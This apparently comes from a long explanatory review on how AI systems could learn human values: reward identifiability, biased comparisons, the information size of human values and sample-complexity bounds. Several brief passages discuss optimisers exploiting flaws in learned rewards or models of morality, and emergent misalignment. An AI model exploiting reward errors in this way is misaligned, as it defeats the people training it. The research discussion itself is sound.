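*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses mathematically how much behaviour can reveal about a person's reward function. Even with the right model of how people turn desires into actions, several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Some of the differences between them are harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which option is best. But adding the same amount to every step is harmless only if the number of steps is fixed, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, because longer journeys would otherwise gain more.

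Other differences begin to matter when the world changes. Suppose a woman presses a button every evening, and it always takes her to the balcony. She may like the balcony, or she may like pressing the button. Both explanations work until someone rewires the button so that it takes her to the cellar. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for how one method of estimating rewards goes wrong:

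estimated reward = true reward + discounted expected value of the next situation − value of the present situation

The expected value of the next situation depends on where her actions led while researchers were watching. In 2021, Haoyang Cao and colleagues showed that combining data from several environments can reduce this kind of ambiguity. For example, an observer who saw what she did after the rewiring could tell the two explanations apart.

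Behaviour alone can't separate patience, beliefs and rewards, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also explains how knowing one can help researchers estimate another. For example, a tennis player wants to win the game, so researchers can set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing and, with some further restrictions, estimate what the player believes about each serve. They can't do this for most of life, because nobody knows the rewards in advance.

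A person's biases can also look like features of their surroundings. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers users with confirmation bias, who give too much weight to feedback they like. To a passive observer, a biased user in one environment can look exactly like an unbiased user in another environment with differently scaled rewards. In a simplified case, a biased person who counts a benefit of 1 twice behaves the same way as an unbiased person who receives a benefit of 2.

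Even the best model of a person will be partly wrong, and a small error in the model may lead to a large error about what they want. In the earlier example of hyperbolic discounting, smoking was worth 4 to the smoker at once and abstaining was worth 10 two days later, with k at 1. A learner that knows k infers from her choice to smoke only that smoking is worth more than a third as much as abstaining, which is true. If it instead sets k to 0, assuming that she weighs both days equally, it wrongly infers that smoking is worth more than abstaining and so is better for her.

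Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the estimated rewards. The errors shrank as the models improved, which suggests that better psychology would help. Skalse and Abate also cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that a wrong assumption about which options people had can be catastrophic. For example, a commuter who never takes the train might dislike trains or might have no station nearby.

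### Recordings that mislead

*Data for IRL*, a summary of a summer research project on inverse reinforcement learning, describes several ways a recording can leave out what a learner needs to know. Suppose a man wants to get somewhere quickly but takes a long route because he doesn't know about a shortcut. A learner that assumes he knows about it may infer that he enjoys something along the way. More recordings of people who don't know about the shortcut would strengthen this mistake.

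A recording can also be too short to show what someone wants. People often work for a long time towards a reward at the end, and a few steps may fit many goals. In one example from the project, the observed part of a route would have been the best way to reach any of six places.

A different problem arises when the data omit something that affects behavior. In another example, a simulated agent walks to one corner to fetch a key, then to another to open a chest. If the data don't record whether the agent has the key, the first part of the walk seems pointless. One standard method inferred that the agent found some reward along the route. A related method did much better in this case, but it doesn't solve the problem in general, because no dataset records everything that affects what people do.

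People also follow social norms they don't agree with, and act differently on drugs. If a normally gentle man becomes aggressive after taking a drug, a learner given data only on his behavior afterward may infer that he wants to hurt people. A longer recording would show him taking the drug. Observing people in several settings could help separate values from norms, since someone may follow a norm at work and ignore it at home.

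### Comparisons that people make in a hurry

Pairwise comparisons seem more direct, because people choose the option they consider better. But they often have little time, and it is easier to notice that a reply is long or fluent than to find a subtle mistake. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this with

log odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

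The log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing A. The values are the ones people would assign after considering everything relevant, and the default covers habits such as favouring the first reply or the longer one. An even split could mean that two replies are equally good, or that one is much better for a reason nobody noticed. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a tie.

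Uneven attention can even put replies in the wrong order. Suppose replies A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is the easiest to see. The majority picks the better reply in every pair. But if each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a score of about 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0, ranking B first because it beat C so often.

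Xing proves that more comparisons or a more flexible reward model can't fix this without further assumptions. When 60% of people choose A over B, the log odds are about 0.4. With attention at 1, this could mean that A is better by 0.4 and there is no default, or that B is better by 1 but a default of 1.4 favours A. The votes would split the same way in both cases, so collecting more of them can't show which explanation is right.

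Votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' replies, show some sign of the problem. Xing found inconsistencies in them too large to be sampling noise. In these cases, the results for A against B and for B against C don't add up to the result for A against C, so no single set of scores can represent them. This fits the theory of limited attention, although people with different tastes could produce similar patterns.

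### What could narrow the answer

Designers can add assumptions about how people reason. If they assume that people tend to pursue what they want, they can exclude the planner that chooses the lowest reward. If they also assume that people's desires affect their behaviour, they can exclude the planner that ignores rewards. Neither assumption distinguishes the contented neighbour from the smoker who gives in. To distinguish them, designers have to decide how much a choice made during a craving should count, and they can't check that decision by observing behaviour.

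Alternatively, a machine could learn people's biases together with their desires. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents this as the main alternative to adding details by hand. If the machine learns both from the same behaviour and prefers simple explanations, Mindermann and Armstrong's result applies. Researchers could first study people in tasks with known goals. They might learn how far ahead the smoker plans by watching her play chess, but they would have to assume that she plans her evenings in a similar way. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested learning biases and rewards in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties. A commenter on *Data for IRL* thought both routes looked very hard and expected comparisons to work better, though Xing's results show that comparisons also need assumptions.

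People's statements about their desires can also distinguish between explanations that fit their behaviour equally well. If the smoker says she wants to stop, this supports the fourth row of the table over the first. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* includes direct statements among the things that can settle such cases, but only if they are reliable. Speaking is also behaviour, so a machine has to assume that people usually mean what they say and know what they want. But people are partly blind to their own biases, and a polite smoker might tell her doctor that she wants to stop when she doesn't.

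Experiments can also help. If researchers show the man the shortcut and he takes it, he probably wanted to arrive quickly. *From Observation to Intervention* recommends intervening to distinguish biased users from unbiased ones. But an experiment may change the person, and it only reveals more of what they would do. Mindermann and Armstrong already assumed that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so experiments still need an assumption about how desires lead to actions.

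Brain scans don't avoid this problem either. Even if people know what they want, and that information is somewhere in their brains, a machine would need to know which brain processes count as wanting and which count as habit or error. Labels for some parts of the brain might reduce how much more help it needed, but someone would have to supply them.

Human writing contains many judgements of this kind. When people write that someone gave in, made a mistake or regretted a choice, they distinguish what the person did from what the person wanted. A language model can learn from these judgements as well as from behaviour, so Mindermann and Armstrong's result doesn't rule out the knowledge that Barnett attributes to GPT-4. The model also learns the assumptions behind these judgements. Where writers disagree about what counts as a mistake, its designers still have to choose between their views.

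Finally, an AI can leave some questions open if every plausible answer supports the same action. An assistant doesn't need to know whether a user likes the balcony or the button if she only asks for a repair that restores the old connection. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) takes a similar view of training on human feedback, which can produce useful behaviour even though comparisons only partly determine the reward. Leaving questions open works only after some assumptions have narrowed the possibilities, because if every reward function remains possible, any action will score badly under at least one of them. When the plausible answers support different actions, the AI has to ask or hold back, and a powerful AI in unfamiliar circumstances might have to do so often.

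## How much information a description of human desires contains

An AI would need a complete description of human desires if it could never consult anyone again, but not if it could ask its users what they want. Estimates of the description's length vary widely, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about what the AI already knows and how much computing power it has.

The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A program of about 20 characters can produce a million-character string that alternates between 0 and 1, by repeating "01" 500,000 times. The shortest program for a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to copy out more or less the whole record. The first million digits of pi look just as random, but a short program can calculate them. No general method can find the shortest program for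 an object, so in practice researchers can only show that it is at most a certain length, by producing a program of that length.

### What the complexity thesis claims

Yudkowsky argues that an AI that has to do the right thing "without further looking at humans" would need goals containing a large amount of information. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) extends this claim to idealised preferences, the ones people would have after examining and revising their own judgements. If that is right, reflection would simplify values much less than Muehlhauser and Helm hoped it might.

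Part of the argument is that describing what people want takes many independent facts. Yudkowsky imagines designers explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI, which first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation and some labelled examples, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The designers say that relationships have to be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. The AI learns something from each answer that it couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

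He also expects attempts to compress these facts into one principle to fail, as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of everything to pleasure did. His main reason is a counting argument. There are 2^8,000 strings of 1,000 bytes, but only about 2^7,920 programs of 990 bytes or fewer, so only about one string in 10^24 can be shortened by even 10 bytes. But this argument applies to strings picked at random, and human values were shaped by evolution and culture. English text, which also comes from people, compresses to a fraction of its length. The counting argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a one-line formula could capture everything people want, but it doesn't reliably show how long the real description is.

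The thesis allows some short solutions. It doesn't cover what Yudkowsky calls "meta" solutions, such as CEV or an AI that asks about ambiguities, because these collect information from people after the programmers have finished. He also excludes tiny programs that nobody could responsibly run. For example, a program with perhaps 100 states might pick out human values by re-running evolution, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species to find one like humanity.

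A commenter on Yudkowsky's page doubted that the exact length of a description of human desires matters. The commenter argued that even if everyone wanted only as much diamond as possible, people wouldn't be ready to commit irrevocably to one definition of diamond. Yudkowsky replied that the length still matters if it is also hard to specify modest requests, such as getting an AI to paint every car pink without filling galaxies with pink cars.

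### A rough estimate in bytes

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tries to put a number on how much information about people an AI would need at the start before anyone could trust it with a task such as curing cancer, and trust it to keep learning what people want. This is a smaller quantity than the one in Yudkowsky's thesis, because the AI keeps consulting people. The author suspects that a final model of human values, in any usable form, would be "truly vast".

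The estimate begins with an upper limit on the data that an AI with unlimited computing power would need. Given the human genome, the genomes of enough crops to feed people, and some basic chemistry and climate data, such an AI could simulate whole societies and study them indefinitely. The author puts the size of this data at about "10Gb", which could mean gigabits or gigabytes. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each takes two bits, because there are four possible letters, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes (GB). Wheat's genome is about five times as long and would add roughly 4 GB. Together the two genomes take up about 5 GB, which is more than 10 gigabits (1.25 GB) but less than 10 gigabytes.

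No real AI could run that simulation, so the author bases the estimates on books that a roughly human-level reader could use. The high figure comes from 100 textbooks of 1,000 pages on each of 100 subjects, including medicine, sociology and ecology. The low figures come from what zookeepers read to keep a species alive and what parents read to raise a child. The table recalculates each figure at 3,000 bytes per page of plain text, taking "a handful" of parenting books to mean five of 300 pages each. It also assumes that the author's own figures are in bytes.

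| Books | Pages | Plain text | Author's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 textbooks | 10 million | 30 GB | 100 GB, or 1,000 GB with illustrations |
| 20 books on zookeeping and veterinary medicine | 20,000 | 0.06 GB | 0.1 GB, or 1 GB with illustrations |
| 5 parenting books | 1,500 | 0.0045 GB | 0.01 GB |

The author multiplies the parenting figure by ten to allow for what parents learn elsewhere, mainly from their own parents. The final range is 10^8 to 10^12 bytes, or 0.1 to 1,000 GB. Illustrations make up most of the top figure, and without them the library would take up about 30 GB.

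The low end depends on generous assumptions. Some species barely breed in captivity, and the author accepts a zoo's standard of care only as a starting point that people could improve by complaining. Parents also have an inborn ability to imagine how a child feels. To make up for the AI's lack of this ability, the author gives it a language model and leaves the model's size out of the total, because developers will build one anyway. The 0.1 GB is therefore the length of a description for an AI that already knows a great deal about people.

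### Whether small errors are tolerable

A description this long will contain mistakes. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve none of the value, for example if the missing 50 bytes required someone to be conscious. MIRI compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which doesn't connect the caller to somebody 90% similar to the person they wanted. It also describes an alien species that shares nearly all human values but hardly ever gets bored, and so might spend most of its resources replaying one perfect experience with slightly different pixels.

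*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* objects that the digits of a phone number have nothing to do with the character of the person who answers. Knowledge about looking after people has more structure, with a small core of essentials and a lot of detail. A bad parent might agree with 90% of the sentences in a good parenting book, and the harmful mistakes are often few and obvious. The paper predicts that 99.9% accuracy would probably be survivable, provided the essentials were right.

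That condition is hard to meet. In a library of 10 million pages, 99.9% accuracy leaves 10,000 pages wrong. If 1% of the pages (100,000) were essential and the errors fell at random, about 100 essential pages would be wrong. Even one could do serious harm, as in the paper's example of a doctor who has memorised 99.99% of a medical textbook but believes that large doses of strychnine cure colds. To expect fewer than one error among the essential pages, designers would need better than 99.999% accuracy on those pages. The phone-number analogy therefore holds only for the essential pages, and the designers would have to know which pages those are.

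The author also imagines humans discovering the remains of an extinct alien civilisation, including its books, videos and online forums, and deciding to raise a new generation of its children using lifelike puppets. The author puts the chance of a disastrous first attempt below 10%, and the chance of soon doing better than abusive alien parents above 50%. These guesses are plausible, but they assume that the humans can translate the aliens' writing, want to help, start with a small group and can try again. An AI that was already more powerful than its designers might not let them try again.

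*But exactly how complex and fragile* suggests that learned descriptions go wrong in milder ways than written ones. Someone listing the features of a face might forget the nostrils, whereas a system trained on photographs usually produces something very like a face. It also argues that if AI gains influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people correct its errors faster than the errors do harm. A commenter objected that any maximiser would look for flaws in its model of human morality and exploit them. The experiments on reward models support this objection, since hard optimisation exposed errors that would hardly have affected an average reply. The tolerable error therefore depends on how hard the AI optimises, and the LessWrong estimate assumes a cautious AI.

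### Why the genome and computing power mislead

The genome mostly specifies how a brain learns, so it may not limit how complicated human values can be. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that the genome builds in fairly simple circuits and learning systems, and that values develop from these. A comment on *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* adds that a brain with a short reward function can still learn complicated values from complicated experience.

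A full description would therefore need the genome and a record of the person's experience. Suppose someone hears or reads 10 million words a year for 30 years. At six bytes a word, that is 1.8 GB, more than twice the size of the genome, not counting anything else the person saw or felt. The LessWrong estimate allows for this by applying the genome figure only to values that don't depend on history or social context. A simulation that started from genomes would produce people with some culture, but that culture might not include cigarettes.

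The measure is also less useful because it assumes unlimited computing power. If the shortest program for a person simulates the whole universe, as Christiano warned it might, human values could have a description far shorter than a genome, but nobody could use it. A more useful measure is the length of the shortest description that a reader with realistic computing power could use. By that measure, the 30 GB library is a better description than the genome, because the reader only has to read it.

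A description can also be much shorter if its reader already has other information. A commenter on the LessWrong estimate argued that the relevant quantity is the information needed to specify human values given a snapshot of the internet. Suppose an AI has access to a catalogue of 100 million books. Picking out one book takes about 27 bits, so a reading list of 10,000 textbooks takes about 270,000 bits, or 34 kilobytes (KB), which is almost a million times shorter than the textbooks themselves.

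This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's thesis, because the AI still relies on a large amount of information from people. But it changes the practical problem from writing that information down to identifying the right sources and making sure the AI can understand them. The AI would also have to care about what it read, and giving it the right sources can't guarantee that.

### What it costs many people to agree

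These estimates treat human values as a single body of facts, but different people know and believe different things. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and AIs would have to communicate to reach agreement. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with their own beliefs about which state the world is in, then exchange messages and update those beliefs. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

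If ε is 0.1, for example, a smoker who expects a plan to score 0.70 for privacy and an assistant that expects 0.65 are close enough. Exact agreement would cost more. Nayebi derives a lower bound for the hardest cases, which applies even to perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power:

bits exchanged ≥ a constant × M × N² × log(1/ε)

The proof in an earlier version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), gives each agent a private number and makes the score depend on the sum. A message of t bits can distinguish at most 2^t cases, so the chance that two agents end up within ε of each other is at most 2ε × 2^t. They therefore need

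t ≥ log₂[(1 − δ) / (2ε)]

With ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.1, this is about 5.5 bits. In the proof, the total is this figure times the number of pairs of agents and the number of objectives. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so five objectives require about 1,240 bits. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the total, while 20 agents form 190 pairs and require about 5,200 bits for the same five objectives.

Multiplying by the number of pairs is doubtful, because a message between two agents can also help others, as it can in this example. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, but they could pass a running total down a line and send the result back in 198 messages. The messages would have to be somewhat longer to keep rounding errors small, but total communication would grow only slightly faster than the number of agents, and much more slowly than its square. It would still rise with the numbers of agents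 and objectives, because every agent holds private information and each new objective brings more of it.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives instead. The formula alone doesn't support this conclusion. Even with the doubtful multiplication, 1,000 objectives and ten agents would require only about 31 KB. The amount of data becomes prohibitive if there are as many objectives as possible states of the world, since 30 independent yes-or-no facts produce over a billion states.

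Nayebi also shows that agents who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling can miss a disagreement about a rare event. If their beliefs differ only about something with a one-in-a-million chance, they may need on the order of a million samples to find out. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating on the situations where a mistake would be most dangerous, because covering all situations equally would take far too many samples.

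In a forum discussion of the lower bound, one participant suggested that pretraining might make the requirement manageable. Even if human values are very large, complex and fragile, developers would only have to supply a pointer to them if a model could deduce nearly all of them from its training text. Another participant replied that the bound still applies, because a pointer is a compressed index into a large set of possibilities, which pretraining has to distinguish. The first participant agreed but said that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. Thirty trillion tokens of training text hold about 10^15 bits, more than the network can store.

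That is 125,000 GB, or 125 times the top of the LessWrong range, and developers collect it anyway. Pretraining can therefore supply much of the information, but only what people have already written down. In Nayebi's model, the bits that are hard to obtain are the ones each agent holds privately. Existing text doesn't record, for example, whether a particular smoker wants tonight's order held until morning.

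## How many examples a learner needs

To find out what she wants tonight, an assistant has to ask her or watch what she does, and each answer carries little information. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, which is enough to separate two equally likely possibilities. It carries less if people make mistakes. Suppose a person picks the better option with probability p, and the learner has no idea beforehand which option is better. One choice then carries

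information in bits = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

If p is 73%, as in the earlier example of noisy rationality, this is about 0.16 bits. At 88% it is about 0.47 bits, and at 55% it is less than 0.01 bits.

At the low end of the LessWrong estimate, a description of human values takes 10^8 bytes, or 8 × 10^8 bits. If comparisons were the only source of information, a learner would need at least 800 million error-free comparisons, or about 5 billion that were 73% accurate. At a minute each, 5 billion comparisons would take about 42,000 people a year of full-time work. This is a minimum, because it assumes that the learner can never predict an answer better than chance. If the learner is already 95% sure what an error-free person will say, the answer provides only about 0.29 bits on average.

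In practice, pretraining supplies most of the information, and comparisons only have to narrow down the interpretations a model already has. If 1,000 equally likely accounts of what someone wants remain, ten perfect answers are enough to single one out, provided each question splits the remaining accounts in half. At 0.16 bits per answer, it takes at least 62 answers. People can also explain their choices. A smoker who rejects a suggestion and says why in a sentence conveys much more than one bit.

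These figures are the most information a learner could get from an answer. Sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence, also depends on what the learner assumes and how it learns.

### Twenty billion demonstrations

*Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* calculates that learning complex values by watching people could take 20 billion demonstrations. It uses a formula that Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for a learner that watches an expert perform a task.

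The learner knows k features of each situation, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit another car, each with a value between 0 and 1. The expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features. The learner doesn't know the weights, but their absolute values add up to at most 1. Later rewards count less, by a factor of γ for each step of delay. The total reward therefore can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

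The learner first averages the discounted total of each feature over all the demonstrations. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, works out the best policy for those weights, and repeats until no weights give the expert more than a tiny advantage. A mixture of the policies it has found then produces nearly the same feature totals as the expert, so it earns nearly the same reward whatever the true weights are.

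The learner needs enough demonstrations to make its averages accurate. To come within ε of the expert's total reward with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to have

number of demonstrations ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the values in the post, the formula gives:

| Discount factor γ | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 million | 210 million |
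| 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post describes an ε of 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but ε is in the same units as the total reward. When the maximum total is 100, an error of 0.1 is only 0.1%. A 10% error corresponds to an ε of 10, for which the formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations for 10 features and 2.1 million for 1,000. The post's figures for the same discount factor are 10,000 times larger.

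The large gap between the numbers of demonstrations needed for 10 and 1,000 features comes mostly from the method of proof. Abbeel and Ng combine the errors in all the feature totals. But the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so the error in the reward can't exceed the largest error in any single total. Each demonstration also helps to estimate every total. Syed and Schapire use these facts in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* to prove a bound in which the number of features appears only inside the logarithm. For a 10% error, with no other sources of error, their formula gives about 10,800 demonstrations for 10 features and 19,100 for 1,000. They believe the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. If so, a hundred times as many features would require less than twice as many demonstrations, whereas the post's calculation gives nearly 200 times as many.

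Both formulas give a number of examples that is enough even in unfavourable cases, and a learner may need far fewer. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid of 128 × 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which contained rewards. The formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations for 64 features and a 10% error, but the algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few. It needed fewer still when they told it which regions held rewards. In a driving simulator, it learned each of five driving styles from a single two-minute demonstration.

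Komanduru and Honorio (2021) derived a lower bound, or minimum number of examples a learner needs, for inverse reinforcement learning. It grows as n log n, where n is the number of possible states of the world. Thirty yes-or-no facts produce about a billion states, for which n log n is about 2 × 10^10, before multiplying by an unknown constant. Abbeel and Ng's formula doesn't depend on the number of states, because their learner assumes that the same few features determine the reward everywhere. What it sees in one state therefore tells it about others.

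Abbeel and Ng's learner therefore depends on having the right features. If the features don't capture the reward exactly, the learner does worse by an amount proportional to the part they miss, and more demonstrations don't reduce this error.

### Performing like someone who smokes

Abbeel and Ng guarantee that the learner will perform about as well as the expert, but they say it may never recover the expert's true reward function. Their algorithm learned five driving styles, including one that consisted of hitting as many other cars as possible.

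This guarantee is of little use to the smoker who wants to stop. If she smokes on 29 evenings out of 30, a learner that matches her feature totals will arrange for her to smoke about as often. Syed and Schapire point out that such a learner performs close to the level of the expert it learns from, even when that expert performs badly.

Their own algorithm can do better than the expert if designers tell it, for each feature, whether more is better. Suppose the designers say that health, savings and time with friends on the balcony are all good. The algorithm might find a routine that keeps the evenings on the balcony and improves her health and savings, which would leave her better off however she weighs the three. But the designers would also have to decide whether smoking itself is good or bad, and she and her contented neighbour differ on that.

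### Whether values have few dimensions

The author uses this calculation to argue that AI can learn human values only because evolution squeezed motivation through a few narrow channels, so that perhaps ten dimensions drive people's behaviour instead of thousands. On this view, the inconsistency of human values is a hopeful sign, because it suggests that they were compressed, which loses detail. The author is confident in the argument's direction but not in the numbers.

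As evidence, the post cites a study in which four directions in a model's internal activity reproduced nearly all of the effect of preference training. A commenter added that in many experiments on emergent misalignment, one or a few directions control whether a model behaves badly across unrelated subjects.

Another commenter replied that a single direction in a model is not a short description of goodness. A model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one 16-bit number. The number is useful only to a model that has already learned what elephants are.

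The first commenter agreed that the content of the concept is in the network's weights. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 8 GB at one byte each, and it stores much besides morality, so a decent approximation of goodness must fit in less than that. The commenter also guessed that fewer than ten components would explain most of the variation in how people rate actions. Even if this is right, a model could predict 95% of the variation in people's ratings and still be wrong about the rare actions that do the most harm.

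The two sides measure different quantities. The number of dimensions is the number of weights a learner must set once it has the right features, whereas a full description must also include the features. Ten weights of 16 bits each total 160 bits, which would take at least 1,000 comparisons at 0.16 bits each. The features might take up gigabytes, but a pretrained model may already have them. So if values have few dimensions, developers could need far fewer judgements even if values are not simple.

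The post also proposes a test. If about ten dimensions drive people's judgements, a model's predictions should stop improving much after about 150 comparisons. A levelling-off would be weak evidence by itself, because it could also happen if people answer inconsistently or if the model can't represent the rest of what they care about.

### When only a few features matter

Researchers have derived similar results for comparisons. With d features and n comparisons, the error in the learned weights falls as d/n at best, so a learner with twice as many features needs twice as many comparisons. But people may consider only a few features when they choose. If only k of the d features matter, Yao, He and Gastpar, in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, show that the error can fall as

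(k/n) × log(d/k)

Suppose 10 of 1,000 features matter and the learner needs an error of 0.01. Leaving out constants, the ordinary rate requires 100,000 comparisons and the faster one about 4,600. The learner doesn't have to know in advance which ten matter. It adds a penalty for the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and the logarithm accounts for the extra comparisons needed to find the right ones. The method also needed fewer comparisons in experiments on artificial data and on data for aligning language models.

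This result depends on how features vary in the data. If both options are safe in every comparison, people's choices provide no evidence of how much they care about safety, and the penalty will push the weight on safety to zero. The learner could then predict everyday choices very well and still assign no value to safety, even though people would consider it essential in an emergency.

### Many values at once

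The number of examples a model needs also depends on how many different values it has to learn. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) analysed direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The paper used personas, such as "risk-averse", each with 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't. For each statement, the model has to answer yes or no when asked whether it would say it.

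They tracked the model's margin on each statement, which measures how far training has moved the model towards the right answer. A positive margin counts as correct. Each training example changes the margin on a new statement in proportion to how similar the model's internal representations of the two are, raising it if they have the same answer and lowering it if they have opposite answers.

Suppose a new statement about safe investments should get a yes. It has a similarity of 0.6 to a training example whose answer is yes, and 0.5 to one from another persona whose answer is no. If both examples have equal weight, their effects nearly cancel, leaving only 0.1 toward yes. With one persona, there would be no opposing effect. Im and Li's guarantees therefore depend on how many concepts the data contain and how similar the responses are, and training reaches a given accuracy sooner with more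 examples of each concept. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2025) develops this into a bound on errors that shows how hard it is to learn a wide set of values.

If each value needs its own examples, the total grows at least in proportion to the number of values. At 1,000 statements each, 100 personas require 100,000. The total could be smaller if values overlap in the right way, but a model that treats unlike statements as similar will generalize incorrectly from them.

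An earlier paper, *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024), tested whether it helps if a model judges similarity as people do. Simulated agents repeatedly chose among ten actions, drawn at random from a set of 50. After each choice, the agent received a score that reflected human judgements of the action. Each agent had a fixed table of how similar the actions were to each other, and used it to guess the scores of actions it hadn't tried. After a penalty for stealing candy, for example, an agent should avoid other actions that people consider similarly harmful.

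Agents with more human-like tables learned faster, took fewer harmful actions while learning and did better on actions they had not seen before. This held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. Mathematical analysis of a simplified case suggested that mistakes about how a new action resembles familiar ones do more damage than mistakes about how the familiar ones resemble each other. Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient. Their finding fits the argument that pretraining reduces the need for feedback, though choosing among ten short descriptions is much easier than acting in the world.

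### What millions of comparisons improve

Theory says little about how much a real reward model gains from ten or a hundred times as much data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the gain grows very slowly. They model tuning as a search for the best of many replies whose true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A learner with M comparisons has information about at most 2M replies, and only a fraction p of them are relevant to a particular request. The average gain over the starting model is then at most

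σ × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

K measures how far tuning has moved the model from its starting point. Suppose p is 0.01 and K is large enough not to limit the gain. The gain is then at most 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and at most 4.5σ with a million, so a hundred times as much data raises the upper bound by a little over a third.

The formula also indicates how hard developers should optimise. With 10,000 comparisons, the second term is about 5.3, so moving the model beyond a K of 5.3 can't raise the ceiling and makes the model more likely to exploit errors in the learned reward. Developers can optimise harder as they collect more comparisons, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number collected.

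Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each smaller model to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies to new requests, and had the large model score the chosen replies. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula. The pattern held even when noise had reversed about a third of the labels.

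In the theory, the values of different replies are independent, so a comparison gives no information about replies outside the dataset. A learner that generalises well could beat this limit, but the gains on new requests followed the same kind of curve. However, the judge was a single model with consistent preferences, and Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the pattern with human preferences.

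Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used judgements from real people on a much larger scale. They collected 15 million comparisons from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, by pairing answers that had received different numbers of votes. They then trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and examined three kinds of test:

- The models got steadily better at spotting answers that looked good but contained mistakes or missed the point.
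- On questions with definite answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, the largest model improved consistently, while the smallest didn't improve at all.
- On subjective preferences, more data brought no improvement at any size, and performance sometimes got worse.

Style is part of the explanation. Early in training, a model correctly predicted 82% of votes when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. It gradually learned to predict the second kind and relied less on length. But some of the judges behind the subjective tests prefer longer answers, so a model that had stopped favouring length did worse on those judges' tests. When Wang and colleagues corrected for style, the largest model did better than the middle-sized one on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still didn't help. They suspect that forum users' preferences conflict with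 the judges' in other ways too.

Training on the forum votes first still helped a model learn from a smaller set of human judgements. On a test of high-quality but wrong answers, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about 7,000 comparisons scored 78.9% without the forum training and 86.6% with it. With 800,000 comparisons and no forum training, it scored 83.4%. On a test of which chatbot reply real users preferred, forum training raised the score with 7,000 comparisons from 63.3% to 64.9%, still below the 66.2% that the model reached with 800,000 comparisons alone. Votes on technical questions can apparently replace many judgements about whether an answer is right, but fewer about which answer people like.

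Better labels may matter more than additional ones. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million after checking. Human annotators verified a small set, and language models labelled more using the human verdicts as examples. In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve the initial model, while adding checked ones kept improving it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 comparisons from the checked mixture beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

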